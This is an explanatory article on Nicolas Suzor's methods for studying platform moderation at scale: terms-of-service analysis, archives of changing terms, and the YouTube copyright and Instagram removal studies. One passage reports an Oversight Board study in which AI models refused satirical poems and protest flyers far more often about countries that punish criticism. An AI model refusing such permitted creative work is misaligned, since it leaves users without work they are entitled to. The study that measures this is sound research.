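# Nicolas Suzor on computational methods for studying platform governance at scale

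## Why Suzor says moderation must be studied at scale, over time and across platforms

Content moderation is how a platform such as Facebook or YouTube decides what users may post and what it will remove, hide or restrict. It involves written rules, the people and software that apply them, and procedures for complaint and appeal. Platform governance is the wider subject of how platforms set, apply and change rules for their users, and how governments, campaigners and users try to constrain the platforms.

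Nicolas Suzor, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, studies both. Suzor wrote *Lawless* (2019) and describes it as a book about the power that technology companies have over people's lives and about a "new constitutionalism" to protect people's rights. Suzor also sits on the Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts whose decisions on individual Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts bind Meta, which owns those platforms. A July 2026 report by the Oversight Board (2026) names Suzor as a serving member.

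In 2020 Suzor published a chapter called "Understanding content moderation systems", whose subtitle refers to new methods for studying internet governance "at scale, over time, and across platforms". It appeared in *Computational Legal Studies* (pages 166 to 189), a collection edited by Ryan Whalen on the use of software and statistics to study law. Several of the other chapters analyse court decisions, while Suzor's is about the rules that private companies write and enforce themselves. Two papers from 2019 give reasons for the chapter's focus on scale, time and comparison between platforms.

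### How a platform moderates a post

Suppose a user posts a photograph of an injured man at a protest. The platform already has a rule about violent images. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* explains that platforms have both written and unwritten policies, which typically combine broad statements of value, such as a commitment to free expression, with bans on particular kinds of content and behaviour. The public policies are the terms of service, which are the contract between platform and user, and the accompanying community guidelines. Outsiders do not normally see the unwritten policies, or the detailed instructions to reviewers on how much blood an image may show.

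Next, another user reports the photograph or software flags it to the platform. The software may match it against a list of digital fingerprints of known images, or a classifier, a program trained on past examples, may score it as likely to break a rule. The report and the score stay inside the company.

A person or a machine then decides whether to leave the photograph up, remove it, cover it with a warning, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. Machines are taking on more of this work. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. Other technology companies are also moving towards large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board hopes for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but warns that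 these models carry biases, invent things and struggle with sarcasm and coded language.

Outsiders can see, at most, that a post has disappeared, which may be because the user deleted it. Researchers therefore use the term "potential false positive" for a missing post that seems to have broken no rule. If software blocks a post before publication, outsiders see nothing, and a post that the platform quietly shows to fewer people looks much like an unpopular one.

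The platform may then notify the user of what it did and which rule it applied, and the user may appeal. Both exchanges are private unless the user talks about them or a body such as the Oversight Board publishes a decision. The Transparency Database created under the European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this information public, and Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) used it in *Trading nuance for scale?* to examine moderation practices across the EU.

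Outsiders can read a platform's public rules and see whether a post stays up, but they cannot see the steps in between. Much of the research in Suzor's tradition depends on the black-box method, which means inferring how a hidden system behaves from its inputs and outputs.

### What single controversies leave out

Most people learn about moderation from scandals. In October 2020, nine scholars of the subject complained in *Expanding the debate about content moderation* that research also tended to focus on them (Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2020). They observed that the 2016 election in the United States had drawn attention to misinformation, that the Christchurch shooting had then made hate and domestic terrorism the priority, and that the Covid-19 pandemic had brought attention back to misinformation. These events were important, but together they are a poor sample of moderators'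 everyday work.

Publicised mistakes are poor evidence of how often a platform gets moderation wrong. A hypothetical platform that makes ten million moderation decisions a day and gets 99 per cent of them right makes 100,000 mistakes a day, or three million in a thirty-day month. If journalists and campaigners expose twenty mistakes in a month, all of them genuine and some of them outrageous, those twenty are compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent. They would also be compatible with a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 300,000 mistakes a month, or 5 per cent, which would mean 15 million. The number that become public depends on who complains, who has a following and what reporters find interesting.

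Twenty cases also don't show who is affected by the errors. Suppose a tenth of the decisions concern posts in a language that the platform's software handles badly. If the platform gets 5.5 per cent of those wrong and 0.5 per cent of the rest, speakers of that language suffer 55,000 mistakes a day and everybody else 45,000. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent. The company could truthfully publish that figure every quarter, and nobody outside would learn that one group ran eleven times the risk of the other. To find the difference, a researcher needs disaggregated data, meaning records of individual decisions, rather than aggregate statistics such as the overall error rate.

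An outsider could use a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and detect the gap between languages. If they drew 10,000 of the day's decisions at random and checked each against the rules, they would expect to find about 100 mistakes and could place the true rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. About 1,000 of the sampled decisions would concern the badly served language, with some 55 mistakes, compared with some 45 among the other 9,000. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. But the company holds the list of decisions needed to draw the sample, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

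Suzor, Myers West and colleagues (2019), in *What do we mean when we talk about transparency?*, make the corresponding argument about policy. They want platforms to tell users more about particular decisions, but they also see a major challenge in understanding moderation "at a systems level". They would turn general calls for transparency into a request for large-scale disaggregated data that academics, journalists and civil society groups could analyse. This fits Suzor's earlier proposal, in *Digital constitutionalism* (2018), to use the rule of law as a standard for judging how platforms govern. The rule of law requires, among other things, that like cases be treated alike, which nobody can check by looking at a single case.

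The legal scholar Evelyn Douek later criticized the focus on individual decisions from a different angle in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek argues that it is misleading and incomplete to picture moderation as a kind of online court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another and accountability means giving each user a review afterwards. In Douek's view, this picture leads regulators to demand ever more procedural rights for individuals. On the invented platform, appeals help the users who file them, but the software goes on misjudging posts in one language eleven times as often as posts in the others.

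Claims that a platform is biased, careless or improving are usually claims about rates, which a single case cannot establish. A single case can still prove that a certain kind of mistake happens, and it preserves context that a count loses. The Oversight Board, which includes Suzor, decides cases one at a time. Large samples do not replace close reading, because researchers have to judge each case correctly before they can count the results.

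### What each dimension adds

Studying moderation at scale, in this argument, requires a large number of posts chosen without regard to whether anyone complained about them. *Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube* (2019), a conference paper from the same line of research, calls for new methods and infrastructure to study automated decisions "at scale, over time, and across platforms and jurisdictions", a phrase very close to Suzor's title. The researchers used their own infrastructure to collect a random sample of 59 million YouTube videos and test whether each was still available two weeks after publication.

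The software has to record posts while they are public and check later which are missing, because researchers cannot sample posts that have already been deleted. It must therefore already be running when the event they want to study occurs. Such software commonly collects data through an API, an interface that lets programs request data from a platform automatically, and a company can restrict or close its API. No team can watch 59 million videos, so the investigators trained a classifier to sort them, which reduces accuracy because classifiers make errors.

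A single check after two weeks also can't detect later removals, or distinguish a video that disappeared within an hour from one that stayed up for twelve days. The study covers only one large American platform. It achieved much more on scale than on the other two dimensions it called for, which were study over time and across platforms.

Moderation needs to be studied over time because platforms keep changing it. *SoK: Content Moderation in Social Media* (2022), a review of more than two hundred research papers and fourteen platforms, found that each platform's moderation evolves as new problems appear or old methods prove inadequate. An error rate from one month may therefore describe a system that no longer exists by the time it is published. A longitudinal study, which measures the same thing repeatedly, can catch the change, but it needs planning. For example, to find out whether Meta's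 move to language models has led it to remove fewer innocent posts, researchers need a measurement from before the switch, which outsiders can no longer take.

In 2018 WhatsApp cut the number of times a user could forward a message from twenty to five, and it later reported that some of its measures had reduced forwarding by 25 per cent worldwide. Gillespie and colleagues point out that no outside researcher can confirm the figure, because only WhatsApp can observe behaviour on the app.

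Data collected over time still doesn't show what caused a change. If removals on one platform double in a month, the company may have tightened a rule or adjusted its software, or users may have posted twice as much forbidden material because a war broke out. Other platforms can serve as a rough control. If removals double everywhere, the war is the more likely explanation. If they double on only one platform, that suggests the company changed something, though the war may have mattered more to that platform's users.

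In a related study, *An Export We Don't Want* (2026), Suzor and colleagues at the Oversight Board asked ten AI models from six companies to write satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, and 14 per cent of requests about five that do not. A single refusal would have shown very little, because the models' stated reasons for refusing varied widely. Testing six companies makes the pattern harder to dismiss as one firm's quirk, though an overall rate can hide large differences between firms. Suzor says the team does not know exactly why the gap exists, which is a usual limit of black-box studies because they are better at establishing patterns than explaining them.

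Researchers have been slow to compare social media platforms. The nine scholars wrote in 2020 that academics tend to study one platform at a time, and to pick large, familiar ones where problems are apparent and data plentiful. They found this understandable, because the biggest platforms affect billions of people and set the standard for the rest. At least three of the nine (Patricia Aufderheide, Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández and Sarah Myers West) had already written papers with Suzor, so their statement is not entirely independent support for his view. The habit of studying platforms separately has lasted. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2025) covers Twitter (now X), YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Telegram in separate chapters. Computational methods could make the bias towards large platforms worse, because they need large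 amounts of data and draw researchers to whichever platform supplies it.

Treating Facebook as a stand-in for all platforms causes practical problems. Platforms differ in size, language, technical design and business model, and a law written with Facebook in mind will probably also apply to small services that can least afford to comply. Keller and Leerssen (2020), in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, add that platforms are likely to use their existing systems, staff and tools to meet new legal duties, and so carry the weaknesses of those systems into the enforcement of public law.

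Platforms are also connected to one another. Gillespie and colleagues describe policy staff who move between the major companies, smaller platforms that hire the same outside firms to moderate for them, and a shared database of material that at least one member company has identified as terrorist propaganda. A mistake on one platform can spread to others through any of these connections. For a performer or campaigner who depends on a video site, a payment service and a mailing list, losing all three at once is far worse than losing one, but a study of any one service would record only a single lost account.

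However, platforms are difficult to compare because their rules differ. *SoK* reports that every platform bans certain categories of abuse but that the companies disagree on what else to moderate. If one site removes a nude photograph and another leaves it up, both may have applied their own rules correctly. Counting a removal as an error requires knowing the company's rules on that day, and companies often change them.

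## What the platforms' written rules show

The written rules are the easiest part of a moderation system to study because they are public. In 2016, Suzor read the terms of service of fifteen social media platforms and judged them as he might judge a government's rules.

### A yardstick from the rule of law

In law, terms of service are an ordinary consumer contract. Suzor (2016), in *Digital constitutionalism*, a draft of the 2018 article of the same title, argues that they are also constitutional documents, because they settle who holds power over a space that many people share. In 2009, when users objected to Facebook's new terms, Mark Zuckerberg similarly called the terms a "governing document". Facebook then gave users a vote on changes, which would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. It had withdrawn that commitment by the end of 2012. Of the 668,872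 people who voted on the withdrawal and some privacy changes, 88 per cent were against, but less than 1 per cent of Facebook's users had voted.

Digital constitutionalism is the project of working out what limits this kind of private power should have. Suzor's yardstick for it has five parts:

- Governance should be consensual. Users should know the important rules, have a say when they change, and be able to leave without losing their work or their contacts.
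- It should be transparent, so that outsiders can hold the company to account for how it enforces its rules.
- The company should apply its rules equally and keep them stable enough to guide behaviour.
- Enforcement should be fair, with an independent review for people who lose out.
- Governance should respect human rights, though Suzor sees little agreement on how much companies owe people here.

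Suzor chose the fifteen largest English-language platforms by web traffic, from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn down to Meetup and Ask.fm, though the published article covers fourteen. He looked at five things in each platform's contract: limits on the company's power, the procedure for suspending or closing accounts, the clarity of the rules and their enforcement, how the rules could change, and how disputes would be settled.

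These five headings do not match the five values exactly. A contract can show whether users have a right of appeal but not whether moderators treat like cases alike, and Suzor deliberately set aside the content of human rights to concentrate on procedure. He also warns that the sample leans heavily towards the United States and omits most large platforms in languages other than English. He reports many results as rough proportions, such as "most" or "approximately half", which makes it hard to repeat the study and measure change.

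### What the contracts allowed

In October 2016, Suzor told a conference in Berlin that all fifteen contracts gave the owners "broad, unfettered discretion" (*The Responsibilities of Platforms*, 2016). The clauses on closing accounts are the clearest examples. Facebook's terms before May 2009 let it end a membership "for any reason, or no reason", with or without notice, and most of the fifteen contracts still had similar language seven years later.

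Facebook itself had softened its clause by then. It could withdraw the service from people who broke the "letter or spirit" of its terms, or who otherwise created risk or possible legal exposure for the company. Instagram used almost the same wording. Suzor found this wording the most generous in the sample, but still thought it left Facebook with nearly complete control.

Every contract also let the platform take down users' posts. LinkedIn's contract allowed the company to remove anything "in our sole discretion, with or without notice", so even a user whose post broke no rule would have had no grounds for complaint under it.

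All the companies could change their terms unilaterally. About half promised to tell users about changes, by email or by a notice on the site, and only Facebook promised a chance to comment before a change took effect. Several left it to users to keep checking the terms for changes.

None of the contracts set up a formal internal procedure for disputes. Six required users to accept binding arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and in three of those the platform agreed to pay the costs. Almost all sent disputes to the company's home jurisdiction, so a user in Brisbane whose account a Californian company had closed could have to bring a claim in California. All limited what the company might have to pay, sometimes to about $100.

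Companies seldom rely on these clauses. Suzor describes them as a last line of defence that keeps courts out of arguments over how a platform governs. The finding is therefore about what the companies may do, and a platform with terrible terms could still treat its users well. But the uniformity weakens the usual reply to unhappy users, that they can go elsewhere, because in 2016 they would have found much the same contract on another platform.

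### How researchers track changing terms

A 2016 reading of platforms' rules goes out of date quickly. Google+ and Vine, two of the fifteen platforms, have since closed. In *Evaluating the Legitimacy of Platform Governance*, Suzor, Van Geelen and West (2018) wanted scholars to be able to rank companies' policies and practices so that they could be compared between companies and over time. Comparing policies over time requires a dated record of each version.

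Little is publicly documented about any such dataset of Suzor's own. QUT DMRC, the digital media research centre at his university, listed sixteen public code repositories in about May 2024. None has a description that mentions terms of service. One gathers companies' transparency reports, but its code had not changed since October 2018. The university also holds *Digital media platform newsroom posts*, a dataset by Gillett, Stardust and Burgess (2022), but it contains company announcements rather than contracts, and Suzor is not among its creators. Other teams built the main archives of terms.

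In most of them, a program fetches the web page on a schedule and strips out the menus, banners and other layout to leave the text. The computer's location matters because a company may show European and American visitors different terms. Somebody has to specify which part of the page holds the contract, and that instruction can stop working when the company redesigns its site. Open Terms Archive, which publishes dated versions of online contracts, lists repairing "failing terms" among its volunteer jobs.

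The program stores the cleaned text with its date and compares it with the previous version. Open Terms Archive's *Navigate history* explains how to read the public records, in which deleted words appear in red and new ones in green.

Classifying the change is harder. Suppose a 6,000-word contract says "We may remove content that breaks these rules", and the company changes the ending to "for any reason". Replacing those four words, less than 0.1 per cent of the text, removes the only limit on the company's power to take down posts. A new layout for the section on cookies might alter hundreds of words without changing anything important. A count of altered words would rank the cookie changes as more significant, so somebody has to read both.

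Software can help with the reading. At a 2024 conference, according to a report on snurb.info (2024), Kaspar Beelen, Katherine Ireland and Tim Samples described a method that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Comparing embeddings can reveal that a company has reworded or moved a clause, where a comparison of words would show a deletion and an unrelated addition. The method is less reliable for small words with large legal effects. Changing "will" to "may" can turn a promise into an option while leaving the embeddings very similar.

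### The present archives

The Platform Governance Archive, led by Christian Katzenbach at the University of Bremen, comes closest among current archives to what moderation researchers need. It collects the policies of major platforms and, more recently, of generative AI services. Its main collection, run with Open Terms Archive, now covers 119 documents from 25 services, in the English versions that apply in the European Union. A server in Bremen has checked them twice a day since 20 April 2022. When the checks work, researchers can date a change to within about twelve hours, so they can usually tell which rule was in force when a post disappeared. A separate dataset covers earlier policies.

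Open Terms Archive also lists a collection of 141 documents from 48 generative AI services and a smaller one, for six social media platforms in Ireland, that supports users' appeals.

Harvard's Transparency Hub has much wider coverage, with policy documents from over 300 social media companies, including privacy policies, community guidelines and transparency reports as well as terms of service, according to the Applied Social Media Lab's *Transparency Hub is now open source* (2026). The lab released the code in July 2026. An archive this broad makes it easier to study the small platforms that researchers tend to neglect, though the documents can be hard to find. Teagan D'Addeo, a lead engineer, said in Harvard Law School's *Transparency Hub reveals what you really agreed to online* that the team found some policies in Google Docs and other cloud storage. At least once, documents disappeared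 from the internet after the team began to access them. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that a company was hiding anything.

The best source for the history of platforms' terms is the Longitudinal Digital Terms Corpus, which Samples, Ireland and Beelen describe in *Introducing a New Longitudinal Corpus of Digital Contracts, 1999-2025*. They built it from 861 terms of use (another name for terms of service) on fifty platforms, or about seventeen versions per platform. An earlier version covered 21 platforms and drew heavily on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Such archives let researchers go back to 1999, but with less precision about when terms changed. If a copy from March differs from the next one, from September, a researcher can tell that the terms changed in between, but not when or how many times.

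| Archive | Coverage | How it gets its versions |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Governance Archive | 25 services, 119 documents of several kinds | Automatic checks twice a day since April 2022, plus a historical dataset |
| Open Terms Archive, other collections | Varies, for example 48 generative AI services | Automatic tracking, with a public record of each version |
| Transparency Hub (Applied Social Media Lab) | Over 300 companies, many kinds of document | Gathers and archives documents scattered across the web |
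| Longitudinal Digital Terms Corpus (Samples and colleagues) | 50 platforms, 861 terms of use, 1999 to 2025 | Researchers' reconstruction, with much use of web archives |

Samples and colleagues report that the terms of use in the corpus change frequently, often extensively, and have grown much longer. By contrast, Ireland and Beelen (2026) cite research showing that contracts such as sovereign bonds and merger agreements tend to stay the same even when economic conditions favour revising them. One possible reason for the difference, suggested by the contracts Suzor studied, is that a platform can rewrite its terms without asking its users. The platforms do badly by Suzor's standard of stability, although some of the changes may have improved users' position.

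The two studies differ on clarity. In 2016, Suzor was encouraged to find that more than half of the contracts used plainer English and that a handful of platforms had added simple annotations. Samples and colleagues measured the language itself and found that it stayed complex over the years. They looked at more platforms over a much longer period, so theirs is the better evidence on the general trend. A company can add a simple summary to a contract without making the contract itself easier to read.

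An archive can also help test whether companies announce changes to their policies. In *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), Open Terms Archive examined YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the United States, mainly between August and December 2025. It classified each change by how much notice users got, how the notice reached them, and whether they had any choice. Seven of the fourteen changes it lists took effect without advance notice.

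Platforms did worse with changes to their moderation rules. Three of the four updates to community guidelines came with no advance notice, including a Facebook rule about removing accounts for interacting with violating content. TikTok gave thirty days' notice of the fourth. By contrast, Facebook gave users ten weeks' notice before it began using their conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements, though it offered no way to opt out.

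Open Terms Archive picked these fourteen changes to show the range of practice, so "half" is not an estimate of how often platforms fail to give notice. It also relied on news reports, company announcements and discussion forums to find out what users had been told, and could have missed an email that nobody mentioned in public. At least one classification looks wrong. A YouTube change is listed as having thirty days' notice or more, but the dates given for it are fifteen days apart.

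### Rules on paper and rules in use

Even a complete archive of a platform's rules wouldn't show how the platform enforces them. The archive recorded the date in October 2025 when YouTube took colloidal silver off its list of harmful substances, but it can't show whether moderators had been removing videos about colloidal silver before then, or whether they stopped afterward.

The detailed instructions to moderators may also contain distinctions that the public rules do not. In 2012 the website Gawker obtained manuals that Facebook had given to its outsourced moderators. They banned photographs of illegal drugs except marijuana, and allowed pictures of crushed heads as long as no insides were visible. Public rules can be vague on the point a moderator has to decide. Facebook said it would remove photographs of a fully exposed breast if the child was not "actively engaged in nursing", and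 people kept arguing about what "actively engaged" meant.

Suzor found that platforms never present their community guidelines as complete, because they reserve the right to enforce rules they haven't yet written. A researcher who finds no published rule against a missing post therefore cannot conclude that the company acted outside its contract. Suzor acknowledged in 2016 that the next step was to examine decisions in practice, and called for independent auditing and experiments. A later study of Instagram applied the same rule-of-law standards to posts that had disappeared.

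### The dispute over digital constitutionalism

Other scholars object to the standard itself. *Against digital constitutionalism* grants that the project is an intuitive response to the fear that technology companies are eroding constitutional protections, but rejects it as the remedy. *Faux ami*, whose title is French for "false friend", questions whether digital constitutionalism is a coherent set of values. According to *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, critics also worry that constitutional language may lend legitimacy to the companies' own objectives.

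Edoardo Celeste takes a position between Suzor and these critics. Celeste concludes that social media terms of service could in theory play a constitutional role, but currently have too many shortcomings to do so. This is close to Suzor's reading of the fifteen contracts, which treats them as constitutional documents mainly to show how poorly they fill that role.

Suzor replies to the critics that the yardstick does not require companies to behave like states. In *Lawless*, he writes that governments must meet a higher standard because they control armies and police, collect taxes and imprison people, and that it would be "disastrous" to apply that standard directly to private platforms. In the 2016 draft, he also concedes that platforms can serve small communities with particular needs, and that there may be good reasons for some of their decisions to be unpredictable or unaccountable. In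 those cases, he puts more weight on whether users have really consented.

This answers the objection that a company is not a government fairly well. It is less convincing on the risk of flattering the companies, which could add an appeals process, advertise it as justice and keep all their other powers. Meta's Oversight Board, on which Suzor sits, could be suspected of serving this purpose. But a company that only added an appeals process would still fail Suzor's test if its terms allowed it to close any account for no reason, because the test first requires a limit on the company's power.

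## What can be learned from posts that disappear

Suzor and colleagues tracked posts on YouTube and Instagram to find out what platforms remove in practice. YouTube gave visitors a reason when a video was missing and Instagram gave none, so the researchers could learn very different things from the two studies.

### Collecting YouTube videos before they disappear

Joanne Gray and Suzor chose to study copyright on YouTube because software does so much of the enforcement. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law, a copyright owner can send YouTube a notice asking it to remove a video. YouTube also runs its own system, Content ID, in which software compares uploads with copies of works that owners supply. Each owner decides in advance whether to block matching videos or leave them up and collect the advertising revenue.

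Their 2019 conference paper, *Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube*, describes how they gathered the data. Every ten seconds, a program requested 50 videos from YouTube's search API, all published in a ten-second window one minute earlier. With 8,640 windows a day, it could collect at most 432,000 videos daily. Two weeks after each video was published, the program checked its web page and, if the video was unavailable, logged the reason YouTube gave. It had to use the page because the API doesn't provide the reason a video is missing. *Forgetful by Design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) still lists this among the API's limitations.

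The researchers then sorted the videos by subject. They first applied topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the titles and descriptions of 20,000 videos. They used the results to pick a few kinds of video that matched known copyright disputes. They labelled about 5,000 videos by hand and used these to train a classifier built on BERT, a language model released in 2018. The classifier used only titles and descriptions, and was over 93 per cent accurate on test data.

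The conference paper supports only a rough estimate that one in a hundred videos was unavailable because of a copyright claim. Gray and Suzor report 508,406 such videos and give this as 1.2 per cent. But 508,406 is only 0.9 per cent of their 59 million videos, and 1.2 per cent would imply a total of about 42 million. They don't explain the difference. The count also includes about 80,000 videos that were blocked in the country where their server was located and may have been available elsewhere.

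### What disappeared from YouTube

*Playing with machines* (Gray and Suzor 2020), the full study, used a larger sample of 76.7 million videos. Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry on the article dates the collection to 2016 and 2017. The classifier helped Gray and Suzor isolate about 13 million videos for closer analysis in four categories: full movies, sports, gameplay and "hacks" (tutorials on getting round copy protection).

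Videos in the dataset most often disappeared because users had removed them. Account terminations were the second most common reason and Content ID blocks the third, while DMCA takedowns were the least common. Treating every missing video as a moderation decision would therefore have misclassified the largest group. Earlier large studies had concentrated on DMCA notices, so they missed Content ID, which blocked more videos.

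The categories differed a great deal:

| Category | Removals | Who mostly acted |
|---|---|---|
| Full movies | Very high, with the highest rates of terms-of-service removals and account terminations | YouTube and copyright owners |
| Sports | Very high for both live streams and highlights | YouTube and copyright owners |
| Hacks | High | YouTube, under its terms of service |
| Gameplay | Low | Owners of music in the videos |

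The gameplay result is probably the most interesting. Game publishers could have claimed many of these videos but largely chose not to, and when a gameplay video did disappear, it was usually because of the music. Gray and Suzor conclude that people exercise substantial discretion within a heavily automated system. Even when software finds the matches, the owners' choices strongly affect which videos stay up.

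These rates show how often videos were removed, not how often the removal was a mistake. A very high rate for full movies may mean that YouTube was removing pirated films correctly. To find the mistakes, somebody would have to watch the videos and decide, among other things, whether an exception to copyright applied. The study also counts a video as available if Content ID left it up and sent its advertising revenue to somebody else, although the person who made it might consider that a serious penalty.

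### Whether the YouTube sample was random

Gray and Suzor call their sample random. Whether it was depends on how YouTube's search system chose the 50 videos from each window, because the API has no random-sampling function, as Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) point out in *TubeCensus*. *Creator Hearts* (2024), a study of YouTube comments, used a similar method in 2023, requesting up to 50 of the newest videos every half-hour. It acknowledges that nobody outside YouTube knows how the API picks from the thousands of matching videos, and that this introduces unknown biases. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) reports that an empty search, tried as a substitute for a random sample, returned only 251 videos.

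The limit of 50 can skew a sample even if the search system selects videos without bias. Suppose users publish 40 videos in one window and 200 in another. The program could collect all 40 from the first but only a quarter of those from the second. Videos from busy hours would be underrepresented, and which hours are busy depends partly on where uploaders live.

Two recent audits suggest that the search system also leaves out videos even when the results are below the page limit. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran the same searches on six topics every five days for twelve weeks, with a separate query for each hour of a past four-week period. No hour returned more than 31 videos, well under the limit of 50 per page, yet the results kept changing. By the end, the least stable topics shared only about 46 per cent of their videos with the first search.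 Shorter videos and those with more likes appeared more consistently.

Rieder and colleagues ran eleven searches every week for six months and found that older videos dropped out of the results. For busy topics, YouTube's API returned around 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for each earlier day. Most if not all of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

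Gray and Suzor's design avoids much of this trouble. They searched one minute after publication, before a video could drop out through age and when it would have had hardly any likes. Both audits also used keywords, and took place years after the YouTube data were collected. The audits can't show that the 2016–2017 sample was biased, but they are a good reason not to treat it as random without further evidence.

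Researchers can draw a truly random sample of YouTube videos by trying random identifiers until they find a video. Identifiers are 64 bits long, which allows about 18 quintillion combinations, and according to Eggleston and colleagues, even the most efficient version of this method needs thousands of requests for each video found. The method suits projects such as *Quotidian Web* (2026), which uses random samples to study everyday video around the world. It is less useful for studying removals, because most of the videos it finds will be old ones that have already survived.

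The doubts about sampling matter most for claims about YouTube as a whole, such as the share of all videos that Content ID blocks. The contrast between films and gameplay is more reliable, because sampling bias could have produced it only if the search system favoured films that were about to disappear and gameplay videos that were not.

### Judging a video by its title

A classifier that is 93 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the videos it places in a rare category. Suppose 10,000 of a million videos are full movies, and the classifier is right 93 per cent of the time about both movies and other videos. It would find 9,300 of the movies, but it would also label 69,300 other videos as movies. Only about 12 per cent of the videos it labelled as movies would be movies.

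Gray and Suzor were probably in a much better position than this. Their categories covered about a sixth of the sample, and they checked the classifier's results by hand. But the overall accuracy doesn't measure how many videos in each category were wrongly placed there, and readers need to know that before comparing removal rates.

An uploader who writes "full movie" in a video's title makes it easier for the classifier to find, and easier for copyright owners too, since the DMCA process on YouTube relies largely on text searches. The same film uploaded under a misleading title may escape both. The study's removal rate for films is therefore closer to the rate for openly labeled films, and is probably higher than the rate for all pirated films.

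Some of those titles may also be false. A video called "full movie" might contain only a link to another website, which YouTube could remove as spam. That would help explain why this category had so many terms-of-service removals and account terminations. Rieder and colleagues raise similar concerns about their own keyword matching, which could pick up keyword spam or miss subjects that came up only in the video itself.

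Current AI models can analyse a video's speech and pictures as well as its title. To study removals, though, researchers would need to save this material before it disappeared, and the API does not supply transcripts. Saving 76.7 million videos would be much more work than saving their titles.

### Women's bodies on Instagram

Some users and news outlets claimed that Instagram removed pictures of larger women while leaving up similar pictures of thin ones. Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019) investigated this complaint in *The Rule of Law on Instagram* by testing whether Instagram treated similar images the same way.

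Their software collected the latest 20 images from each of fourteen hashtags, including #curvy, #fitgirl and #stretchmarks, four times a day. About a month later it checked whether each image was still there. Of the 120,866 images, 23,943 (19.8 per cent) were gone.

The researchers selected 9,582 of these to code by hand, about half of them missing and half still available. They left out anything Instagram's rules explicitly prohibited, such as pornography, along with close-ups of faces and pictures of women with different body types. They compared the remaining 4,944 images with a standard scale of ten photographs of women, from thinnest to heaviest. They classed images resembling photographs 1 to 5 as underweight, 6 and 7 as mid-range, and 8 to 10 as overweight.

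A second person independently coded 410 of the images and agreed closely with the first. The labels are more questionable. The scale's designers count photograph 5 as average, so the "underweight" group includes women of average size. Fewer than 20 images matched the two thinnest photographs.

The main results are in odds, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. The odds of an image disappearing are the number that disappeared divided by the number that remained. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 images:

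| Invented group | Gone | Still up | Probability of going | Odds of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 800 | 20% | 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25 |
| B | 100 | 900 | 10% | 100 ÷ 900 = 0.11 |

An image in group A is twice as likely to disappear, but its odds of disappearing are 2.25 times as high. Odds are useful here because the researchers deliberately included so many missing images. Suppose they kept every missing image in the table but only one in ten of the others. Group A would have 200 gone and 80 still up, and group B would have 100 and 90. The probabilities would jump to a misleading 71 and 53 per cent, but the odds in group A would still be 2.25 times those in group B.

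In the real sample, 2,169 underweight images had disappeared and 1,710 remained, compared with 183 and 358 in the overweight group. The odds of disappearing were 2.48 times as high for underweight depictions as for overweight ones (95 per cent confidence interval 2.05 to 3.00), and 1.59 times as high for mid-range depictions as for overweight ones. After Witt and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, the probabilities of disappearing were 24.1 per cent for underweight, 16.9 per cent for mid-range and 11.4 per cent for overweight depictions. Users had complained about the opposite pattern.

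The study's other headline figure is that up to 22 per cent of images were potential false positives. This percentage comes from the adjusted totals, which give an estimated 13,015 missing images out of 60,381. In those totals, each missing image in the coded sample counts for about five and each surviving image for about twenty. The article at one point describes the 22 per cent as a share of the images that were removed, but the researchers had already excluded prohibited images, so every missing image in the coded sample was a potential false positive. Witt (2019), in *A New Black Box Methodology*, calls it a share of the coded sample, but 52 per cent of the images in that sample were missing.

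The 22 per cent is the estimated share of apparently permissible images of women that disappeared within about a month, for any reason. It is close to the 19.8 per cent for everything collected from the same hashtags, and much of it could be routine deletion by users.

### Whether the platform or the user removed it

Instagram users may delete a picture because they regret it, because other people have left cruel comments, or because they want a tidier profile. They can also archive it, which hides it from everyone else. The researchers' software could not distinguish any of these from a removal by Instagram.

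This uncertainty is large enough to reverse the finding. Suppose Instagram wrongly removed 5 per cent of the overweight images and only 1 per cent of the underweight ones, which is the bias that users alleged. If users themselves removed 6.4 per cent of the overweight images and 23.1 per cent of the underweight ones, the totals would be 11.4 and 24.1 per cent, as the study found. Users who post fitness pictures might well delete posts more often than users who post under #effyourbeautystandards.

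Witt and colleagues recognise this limit and say that different habits among users could explain the gap. They also suggest that the claims of bias against larger women "could be overstated". Their data can't support even that cautious conclusion without an estimate of how often each group of users deletes its own pictures, especially since users were the most common cause of missing videos on YouTube. The Instagram study does establish that the three groups of images disappeared at different rates. If a reason had been available for each removal, as on YouTube, the same method could have come much closer to settling the complaint.

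### Newer ways of studying removals

Researchers can avoid the problem of users' deletions by posting the material themselves. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. They report an over-enforcement rate of 45 per cent (videos flagged when they should not have been), which they blame on copyright trolls who exploit the system with bad claims. Because they chose the uploads, they could compare each flag with the work's copyright status, which Gray and Suzor could not do from titles. Private test videos have no viewers to report them, however, so the method tests the software but not the rest of the moderation system.

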